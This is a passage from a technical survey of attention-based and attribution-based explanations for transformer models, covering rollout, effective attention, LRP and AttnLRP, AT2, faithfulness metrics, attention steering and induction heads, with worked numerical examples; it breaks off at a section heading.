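Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods for models like BERT and warned that these methods would favour early tokens in a generative model. In a text of two tokens, for example, the first can attend only to itself. If the second splits its attention equally between the two in every layer, so that there is no sink, then after the residual adjustment it keeps 0.75 of its own information per layer and takes 0.25 from the first token. Rollout multiplies these weights across layers, so after 12 layers it attributes only 0.75¹², or about 3%, of the second token's hidden state to that token and 97% to the first.

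Attention sinks make this worse. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six models, including BERT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In its figures, attention is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and hardly differs between two texts, so it is of little use for explaining a particular output. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that had to find the relevant passage for a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method.

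*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout scores agreed well between different language models, with a median r² (the share of variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for) of 0.86. But the scores barely predicted how much the output changed when the researchers removed parts of the input (r² of at most 0.02). Agreement between models is therefore no evidence that rollout is faithful to any of them.

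Even so, rollout remains common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers, the other being relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the whole network. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tested eight methods on models that answer questions about images, rollout came fifth on one measure for correctly answered questions, with a score of 0.541. The best method, introduced in the same paper, scored 0.603. Some newer versions add information that rollout lacks. *GMAR* (2025), for example, uses gradients to give the heads of an image model different weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the method but makes a narrower claim, using rollout only to describe how attention connects positions and explicitly not to explain how the hidden states change.

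### Different weights with the same output

The remaining problem is that different attention weights in a single transformer head can produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues showed that such alternative weights exist when the text is long enough, and everything computed from the head's output then stays the same too. Jain and Wallace, by contrast, had to search for alternative weights and accepted small changes in the prediction.

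Suppose, for example, that a head's value vectors have only one entry each and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give the same output. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights leaves both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged.

In BERT, attention weights can also change without affecting a head's output when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have entries. For a text of 100 tokens and a head with 64-entry value vectors, updating one token takes 100 weights, and keeping the output fixed puts at most 64 conditions on them. The weights must also add up to 1, which leaves at least 100 − 64 − 1 = 35 independent directions in which they can change. Softmax weights are all above zero, so small enough changes won't make any of them negative.

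BERT still computes only one set of weights for a given text. The result means that nobody could work out those weights from the head's output, and that the alternatives would have the same effect on the rest of the network. It doesn't show how different the alternatives are. It also matters less for short texts, because the weights are normally unique up to 64 tokens. A typical SST sentence is well below this limit, while the average IMDB review is far above it.

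Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Its scores are dot products of queries and keys with 64 entries each, so in a 100-by-100 table of these scores, at most 64 rows can be independent, and the others must be combinations of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 sets of alternative weights for each. Every set would have needed a table with more independent rows than the head could produce.

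This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace inserted weights that the network might never have computed. But the alternatives were constructed at random, and failing to find one that the network could compute doesn't prove that none exists. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are "more identifiable" than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

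### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the ambiguity. They split the weights into two parts, one that has no effect on the output and one at right angles to it. They called the second part effective attention. In the three-token example, it is the original output divided by 1² + 2² + 3², times the values:

(2/14) × (1, 2, 3) ≈ (0.14, 0.29, 0.43)

These numbers again give an output of 2, and both sets of weights in the example produce them. But they add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights add up to 1.

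Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT on five language tasks. They used a trained classifier to sort images of the attention weights by pattern. Vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to separators, were less common with effective attention. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 11.5%, while the share of patterns linking words within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. In the last layer, effective attention generally gave less weight to separators and punctuation and more to ordinary words. Sun and Marasović therefore recommend effective attention for studying transformers.

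The drop they found in stripes on a paraphrase task, from 31.8% to 13.0%, is puzzling. Brunner and colleagues found that ordinary and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the texts in the development set they used from the same collection averaged only 58 tokens. Most of the pictures should therefore have stayed the same. If the software padded short texts with blank positions up to the 128-token limit, that could explain the difference, but part of the change would then have come from the padding.

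The two corrections also give different results for the classification token. It contributes little according to Kobayashi and colleagues' norms, but its effective attention is about as high as its ordinary attention. The results can differ because a norm measures the vector that the head actually added for a token, while effective attention is the smallest set of weights, measured as a vector, that would have produced the same total. In the three-token example, the head gave the third token a weight of 0.2, but its effective attention is 0.43, only because its value is the largest. The norm is therefore the more direct measure of what a token contributed to a head. It also takes less computation, since effective attention requires a separate matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads on every text.

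## AttnLRP and AT2: attributing a model's output to its input tokens

Rollout, vector norms and effective attention all start from attention weights and try to correct them. Bastings and Filippova argue that anyone who wants to know which input tokens mattered for a prediction should instead use saliency methods, also called attribution methods, which are designed for that purpose. AttnLRP, a recent attribution method, passes a score backwards from the output to the input tokens. AT2 uses attention weights, but learns from experiments how much each head should count.

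### The case for saliency methods

Papers on attention as explanation often don't state who the explanation is for. Bastings and Filippova assume the typical user is a developer who wants to understand and improve a model, and therefore needs faithfulness more than plausibility. For that user, they see no good argument for using attention as an explanation. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, while a saliency method usually takes the whole path from the word vectors to the output into account. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since the developer could simply use gradients if they are good enough to be the standard.

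Bastings and Filippova consider convenience a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. They also cite Ding and colleagues, who found in 2019 that saliency methods match words with their translations better than attention does, even though translation was the first task for which researchers plotted attention maps.

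Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the argument depends on the goal and the user. Researchers may want to know what attention heads do, whether or not the heads explain a prediction. Attention may also help other users. In a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues, people finished a task faster with attention trained under human supervision than with ordinary or random attention.

Another reply is that the alternatives to attention can be worse. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets, making 56 combinations. In 18 of these, keeping only the words that the explanation highlighted worked less well than keeping random words. Most of these failures came from gradients, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. A method can therefore take account of the whole computation and still give an unfaithful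 explanation. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method, and they accept that some are unreliable. They add that a list of token scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. It can't express, for example, that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

To turn a gradient from a measure of sensitivity into an estimate of what a token contributed, gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector:

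score of token i = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Here f is the model's output for one label and xᵢ is the token's input vector. Gradient times input still fails when the output is saturated. In the earlier one-number example, the probability was p = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), and the gradient was only about 0.02 at p = 0.99, where x is about 2.30. Multiplying the two gives the word a score of 0.05, although the word alone produced the model's confidence.

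Integrated gradients solves this problem by starting from a baseline b, an input that stands for missing information, such as vectors of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the real text in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∇ᵢf between b and x)

With a baseline of 0, the probability in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.99 along the path, and the word gets a score of 0.49. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the average gradient includes the part of the path where the prediction is still changing, which the gradient at the end leaves out. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

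However, the score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the probability starts at 0.88 and the word's score is only 0.11. Integrated gradients also takes one backward pass per step, and it typically uses 20 or more steps.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, doesn't need a path from a baseline. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each share among the inputs of the layer below, and continues down to the tokens. The total should stay the same throughout, a property called conservation:

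sum of relevance in one layer = sum of relevance in the layer below

In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added. If a unit's value of 10 consists of 8 from one input and 2 from another, they get 80% and 20% of its relevance. Attention is harder because it multiplies computed weights by computed values, and because softmax isn't a sum of separate contributions. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for both the multiplication and the softmax.

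For a product, each factor gets an equal share. Shapley values, a rule for sharing credit that comes from game theory, lead to the same division. Suppose a head's output O is a sum of terms AᵢVᵢ, where Aᵢ is an attention weight and Vᵢ is a value with a single entry. If the output has relevance R, the weight and the value each get half of their term's share:

R(Aᵢ) = R(Vᵢ) = AᵢVᵢ R / 2O

For the softmax, which turns scores zᵢ into weights Aᵢ, the rule is

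R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · sum of all R(Aⱼ))

The table applies these rules to a head that attends to two tokens. Its output is 2, and its relevance is also 2.

| Token | Score z | Weight A | Value V | Term AV | R(V) | R(A) | R(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.41 |
| film | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

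The values and weights together receive a relevance of 2, so the product rule conserves the total. The softmax rule passes on only 0.41 of the 1 that reached the weights. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.59 to a "bias" term, because softmax produces weights above zero even when all its scores are zero. The total is therefore conserved only if one counts this 0.59, which never reaches a token.

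The negative numbers for "film" mean that it counted against the output. Attention weights and rollout can't show this. LRP also starts from the score of a particular label, so its results can differ between labels.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022), treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. In the example, the value of "dull" would get 2.25 and that of "film" −0.25. This is simpler, but it can't credit the words that caused the head to attend to "dull".

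### How AttnLRP performed

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing tokens from the input of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. They replaced the tokens' vectors with zeros one by one, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the model's output score after each step. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. With a good ranking, the score should fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two score curves, which should be close to 0 for a random ranking.

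The two tasks were classifying IMDB reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Achtibat and colleagues had two other models, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, answer questions about a passage, and measured how often the top-scoring token was part of the answer that people had marked.

| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in answer | Flan-T5, top token in answer |
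|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every column, with one tie. Rollout does worse than random scores on Llama 2, which fits the earlier evidence that it works poorly for generative models. Rollout weighted by gradients does much better, so attention can be useful when a method combines it with information about the output.

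The last two columns measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model may use more of the passage than the answer. Their scores also depend on the measure used. When Achtibat and colleagues compared all the positively scored tokens for Mixtral with the marked answer, the overlap was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time.

On Llama 2, AttnLRP's new attention rules account for about half of its improvement over CP-LRP, and a rule for multiplications in the feed-forward networks accounts for the rest. On Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the feed-forward rule, and to 0.96 once the method also covered the router. Even perfectly faithful attention weights would not explain the feed-forward networks or the router.

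LRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find a neuron that helped a small model, Phi-1.5, complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The neuron was most active on texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that changing both neurons together can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the first neuron mattered, because amplifying the second might have been enough by itself.

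AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but it needs far more memory than removing tokens one at a time. A machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors couldn't run AttnLRP on a 70-billion-parameter model with a text of 4,096 tokens, although it could run methods that remove tokens.

### Same function, different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a program arranges its arithmetic. For example, a network might multiply the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes 2 × 3 first, the equal-shares rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate product, whose share then splits into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The most relevant input changes from 4 to 2, although the function is the same.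 Leave-one-out importance is 24 for each input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

You et al. confirmed the problem in a small attention network without softmax that classified handwritten digits. Two versions of the network computed the same function but multiplied in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. But the softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both scores in the "dull film" example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevance from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38.

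Conservation may also fail at the positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding of each token's position, so the relevance that belongs to word order is lost from the total.

### AT2: one coefficient per head

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, takes a more experimental approach. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define a token's influence by how much less likely the model is to produce the same response when that token is removed. One can measure this directly by removing random parts of the input many times and fitting a linear surrogate, much as LIME does, but that takes dozens of runs of the model for every new response.

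AT2 does these experiments once and learns to predict their results from attention weights, which are available at almost no cost. Its score for a source s, which can be a token, sentence or paragraph, is

score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θₕaₕ(s)

Here aₖ(s) is head k's attention to the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₖ is a learned coefficient for that head. The coefficients are the same for every text.

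To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples from a dataset. In each run, they hid each source token with probability one half by blocking attention to it in all layers, and recorded how likely the model was to produce its original response. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with those likelihoods, measured on a logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit.

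For example, suppose that sentence A contains the answer to a question and sentence B is irrelevant. One head gives A attention of 0.6 and B 0.1, and another gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. Averaging the heads gives 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so B looks more important. If the experiments lead to coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the scores become 1.21 for A and 0.28 for B, so A ranks higher.

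Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar, real case. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, read a football report and answered that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One of its heads attended to exactly these three numbers in the report, while others attended to unrelated words. Averaging attention across all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 highlighted the relevant words, as did a surrogate fitted to 256 removals.

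### Accuracy and cost of AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news or answered questions from a given text, and AT2 had to identify which parts of the text influenced each sentence of the response. In the second, a reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote out intermediate thoughts before answering, and AT2 had to identify which thoughts influenced the answer.

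They measured accuracy in two ways. The first was the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the five highest-scoring sources. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, for instance, the log-probability falls by ln 10, or about 2.3. The second was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random removals.

On both measures, AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient method. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted to many removals for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task, so AT2 doesn't seem to just fit the quirks of one dataset.

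Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. A surrogate that needs 32 removals per response would reach 64,000 passes after 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore suits a service that explains many outputs of one model, but not someone who wants to examine a few.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to improve a model's answers. On questions that required combining two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones, they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. Its answers improved more than when they selected passages using average attention or a surrogate based on 32 removals.

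These results show that attention weights can help identify what influenced an output, provided that someone first calibrates them against interventions. They don't justify treating an ordinary attention heatmap as an explanation. On Phi-3.5-mini, the same weights gave poor attributions when averaged across heads and good ones when each head was weighted by a coefficient learned from the effects of removing tokens. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head caused the effect, because the head may only attend to tokens that other parts of the model use.

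The comparison favours AT2 in one respect, because its training target and the test both depend on removing tokens, while gradient methods have no such training. AT2 measures how much a passage influences a response. A high score doesn't show that the passage supports the claim, because a passage can influence a response that misrepresents it.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention of every head to predict the effect of removing an image region, which means 1,152 numbers per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The method was trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable on wrong answers, which developers often most want to understand.

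### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Besides removing tokens one by one, researchers often judge an explanation by two simpler measures from DeYoung and colleagues (2020), which the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes as widely adopted. Let x be the full text, r the highlighted words, and p the probability of a label. In the formulas given by *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), the measures for one text are

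comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should damage the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words should be enough to preserve it. Suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities of a negative label:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| dull slow film | 0.88 |
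| slow film | 0.60 |
| dull film | 0.70 |
| dull slow | 0.90 |
| dull | 0.72 |
| slow | 0.80 |
| film | 0.50 |

Highlighting "dull" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 and a sufficiency of 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16. Highlighting "slow" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.18 and a sufficiency of 0.08. "Dull" is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and "slow" is better by sufficiency.

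A deletion test like the one for AttnLRP barely distinguishes them. If a method ranks the words "dull", "slow", "film", removing them from the top gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, an average of 0.55. Removing them from the bottom gives 0.90 and 0.72, an average of 0.81. The difference is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the ranking "slow", "dull", "film".

### Inputs unlike the training data

Like leave-one-out importance, all these tests have the weakness of running the model on damaged text. The probability of 0.80 for "slow" alone, for example, may reflect how unusual a one-word review is. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that any method or test that erases words has this problem. It also affects the experiments behind both newer methods. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with vectors of zeros, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half of the tokens at a time, neither of which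 happens in ordinary training.

Measuring the area between two deletion curves should help somewhat, because both curves involve the same number of missing tokens, so some of the general damage cancels out. But removing a verb may disrupt a sentence more than removing an adjective, and this measure would not correct for that difference.

The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out, within a stated tolerance ξ:

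|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

If the score for "dull" predicts that masking the word will lower the label's output score by 1.5, and the output score actually falls by 1.4, the error is 0.1. The explanation passes if the tolerance is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.05. The second condition, validity, requires the model's training to have covered the kind of intervention used, as mentioned earlier.

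By this standard, gradient methods typically fail on agreement, because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know what would happen without the word. Methods that remove words typically fail on validity. AT2 is trained for agreement, but the models it explains were not trained to handle texts with half of the tokens hidden.

The paper solves this by changing the model. Its Steerling-8B is trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so it learns that a mask means "no information at this position". Masking a word therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. An existing classifier can gain the same property if its fine-tuning includes texts with masked words, as Andreas Madsen and colleagues proposed in 2024.

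Steerling-8B computes its token scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The integration path passes through vectors partway between the mask and a word, which don't occur in training with whole tokens, so the scores may not fully satisfy validity. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so they don't test whether the token scores meet the agreement condition.

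### Why tests rank methods differently

The disagreement between "dull" and "slow" also occurs with real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. Some measures also depend strongly on settings that their designers didn't document.

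For example, You et al. applied several methods to BERT and calculated two results for each: the correlation of its scores with leave-one-out importance, and the difference between the two deletion curves. Higher values are better for both.

| Method | Leave-one-out, SST | Deletion, SST | Leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
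| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out importance than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better in the deletion test. You et al. treat leave-one-out importance as the reference and conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But in the deletion test on IMDB, leave-one-out importance scores only half as well as either version of LRP. This is probably because long reviews are often redundant, so removing a single word can have little effect even when that word is important.

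The choice of model can also change which method scores higher. Integrated gradients beat rollout on IMDB reviews when Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2, but lost to it when You and colleagues tested BERT. A good score on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

Sun concludes that no single measure is sufficient across tasks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. The choice of measures should also depend on what the user wants to learn. Leave-one-out importance suits a developer who wants to know whether one word changed a decision, while a deletion curve is more useful for finding the group of words that supports the label of a long review.

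## Redirecting attention in GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA

AT2 uses attention weights to predict what would happen without a particular token. Researchers can also test whether attention matters by changing the attention weights inside a generative model and observing the effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models and report almost no benefit. They conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does rather than driving it. However, experiments on individual heads show that changing where a few heads attend can change a model's answer.

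### How attention fades with distance

Dangal and Shakya first measured how much attention tokens pay to the token d places back, averaged over all heads and layers. They call the decline relative to a distance of 5 "degradation":

degradation(d) = 1 − (average attention at distance d) / (average attention at distance 5)

In GPT-2, average attention fell 92%, from 0.0184 at 5 tokens to 0.0015 at 80. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that part of this decline is arithmetic, because softmax divides the same total among more tokens.

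They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help models compensate for the decline. Each function token might collect information from the words around it and pass that information to later tokens. If so, more attention to function tokens should help a model use earlier text.

### A bias towards function tokens

To test this, Dangal and Shakya added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. They tried values of δ up to 2.

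Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1 for the tokens "Ann", "lives", "in" and "Oslo". Softmax gives them weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. With δ = 2, the score of "in" rises from 0 to 2, and the weights become 0.37, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.13. "In" now gets five times as much attention, and the other words get less.

The table shows degradation in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvements. The number of runs is the number of random seeds.

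| Model | Parameters | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement (at best +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | From +2.82 at 15 tokens to −1.53 at 40 tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse at every δ (at worst −5.03) |

In OPT, the bias helped by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and hurt by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya call the net effect approximately zero. They treat the harm to LLaMA-3B as preliminary because it comes from only two runs. That harm was also largest at a δ of just 0.1, which multiplies a token's weight by 1.1 at most. A real effect would normally grow with the bias, so the harm could easily be noise.

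### Did the bias work as intended?

A null result means little unless the intervention changed attention. Dangal and Shakya checked this at δ = 2 and found that average attention to function tokens rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-1B. But they checked only at a distance of 5 tokens, and they acknowledge that the bias may have had less effect at longer distances.

The increase is also surprisingly small. A δ of 2 multiplies a function token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before softmax normalizes the weights. If function tokens already had half of a head's attention, their share would rise by 76%. For a rise of only 16% to 24%, they would need to have about 80% of the attention already, which seems unlikely in models that give much of it to the first token. This calculation ignores changes to the scores in later layers, but the gap between the expected and reported increases is large. The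 reported increase may be small because the check covered all tokens at that distance rather than only function tokens. OPT's figure before the bias, 0.0113, is the same as its average for all tokens in the first experiment.

The paper also leaves unclear what the effects in the table measure. Its only formula for degradation concerns attention weights, and the paper gives no separate measure of the model's predictions for this experiment. If the effects are changes in attention, they show that the bias hardly altered how attention fades, but not whether the model's behaviour changed.

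Dangal and Shakya explain the null result by arguing that function tokens help through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. In another experiment, they inserted commas between content words, where a clause might end. With GPT-2 and a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words inserted at random places. They argue that a new comma creates a new hidden state, while the bias only increases attention to hidden states that are already fixed. But the hidden states are not fixed, because the bias also changes what the function tokens attend to in every layer. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations. The commas also didn't help GPT-2. They only did less harm than the random words, and their better positions could account for some of the difference.

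### Fading attention and fact retrieval

The last experiment tested whether models whose attention fades faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names, separated by filler. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Degradation at 80 tokens (%) | Success at 10 tokens (%) | Success at 80 tokens (%) |
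|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7 | 35.5 | 58.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7 | 36.0 | 84.0 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that degradation does not predict retrieval. They say the gap between LLaMA-1B and OPT is the opposite of what degradation would predict, but their figures show that at 80 tokens, the less a model's attention fades, the better it retrieves. Three models are far too few to establish a link, especially as GPT-2 is only a tenth the size of the others, but the results are not evidence against one.

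The comparison within each model supports their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the distance grew, although attention declined. However, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a different kind of behaviour and also found that average attention was a poor guide to what affects it. The study compared five kinds of message inserted into a language model's text. A message with scrambled words received the most attention, averaged over the heads of one layer, but didn't change the model's behaviour. The only message that changed the behaviour received less attention. The attention data covered just 36 cases.

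### Biasing attention towards instructions

The same kind of bias can have large effects when it is aimed at other tokens. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the attention scores of an instruction, again in all heads and layers. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is larger than any model Dangal and Shakya tested. The success rate rose from 69% to 88% when the instruction was to express an emotion, and from 86% to 93% on tasks that asked for a certain persona. It stayed at 62.5% on question answering.

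The strength of the bias was broadly similar in the two studies. Guardieiro and colleagues multiplied the unscaled weights by up to 20, choosing the best value on separate examples, while Dangal and Shakya multiplied them by up to 7.4. Applying one bias to all heads is therefore not enough to explain the null result. An instruction largely determines what a good answer looks like, whereas extra attention to "of" or a comma usually adds little.

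An earlier method, PASTA (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*), changes only selected attention heads. Users highlight part of a prompt, and PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In one task, LLaMA-7B was given an outdated fact and its replacement, such as an athlete's old and new sport. Highlighting the new fact raised the share of cases in which the model preferred it from 58.5% to 98.8%, even though Zhang and colleagues had chosen the heads using other tasks.

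PASTA worked best when applied to 50 to 100 heads and did worse when applied to all of them. But Guardieiro and colleagues used every head and got better results than PASTA on most types of task. The difference may come from the strength of the change. PASTA gives highlighted tokens a hundredfold advantage, so applying it to every head would leave the model with little information from the rest of the prompt.

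Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, choose heads differently. They compare a token's key vectors when the prompt contains a relevant question and an irrelevant one, and change only the heads whose keys differ enough between the two. In four Qwen3 models, these heads were mostly in the middle and later layers.

### Induction heads

Removing individual heads provides more direct evidence that their attention matters. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage", the head attends from the second "vintage" to "cars" and makes the model more likely to predict "cars" next.

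In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that, in small attention-only models, almost all of this ability seemed to come from induction heads. The paper described its evidence as only suggestive for models that also have feed-forward networks.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two larger models with feed-forward networks, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find the induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens repeated four times and measured how much each head attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with average outputs from other texts.

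In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether four letters followed a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H". Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy.

| Change | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Replace the outputs of induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block only their induction attention | 65.3% | 58.7% |
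| Replace the outputs of random heads in the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

One percent of the heads is only about ten. The third row is the most relevant to the debate about attention, because Crosbie and Shutova left these heads in place and only stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. This hurt performance nearly as much as replacing the heads' whole output, so the model's success depended on where these heads attended.

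Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, also matter for learning from examples. In all three models tested in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing these heads reduced performance on such tasks more than removing induction heads did.

### Retrieval heads

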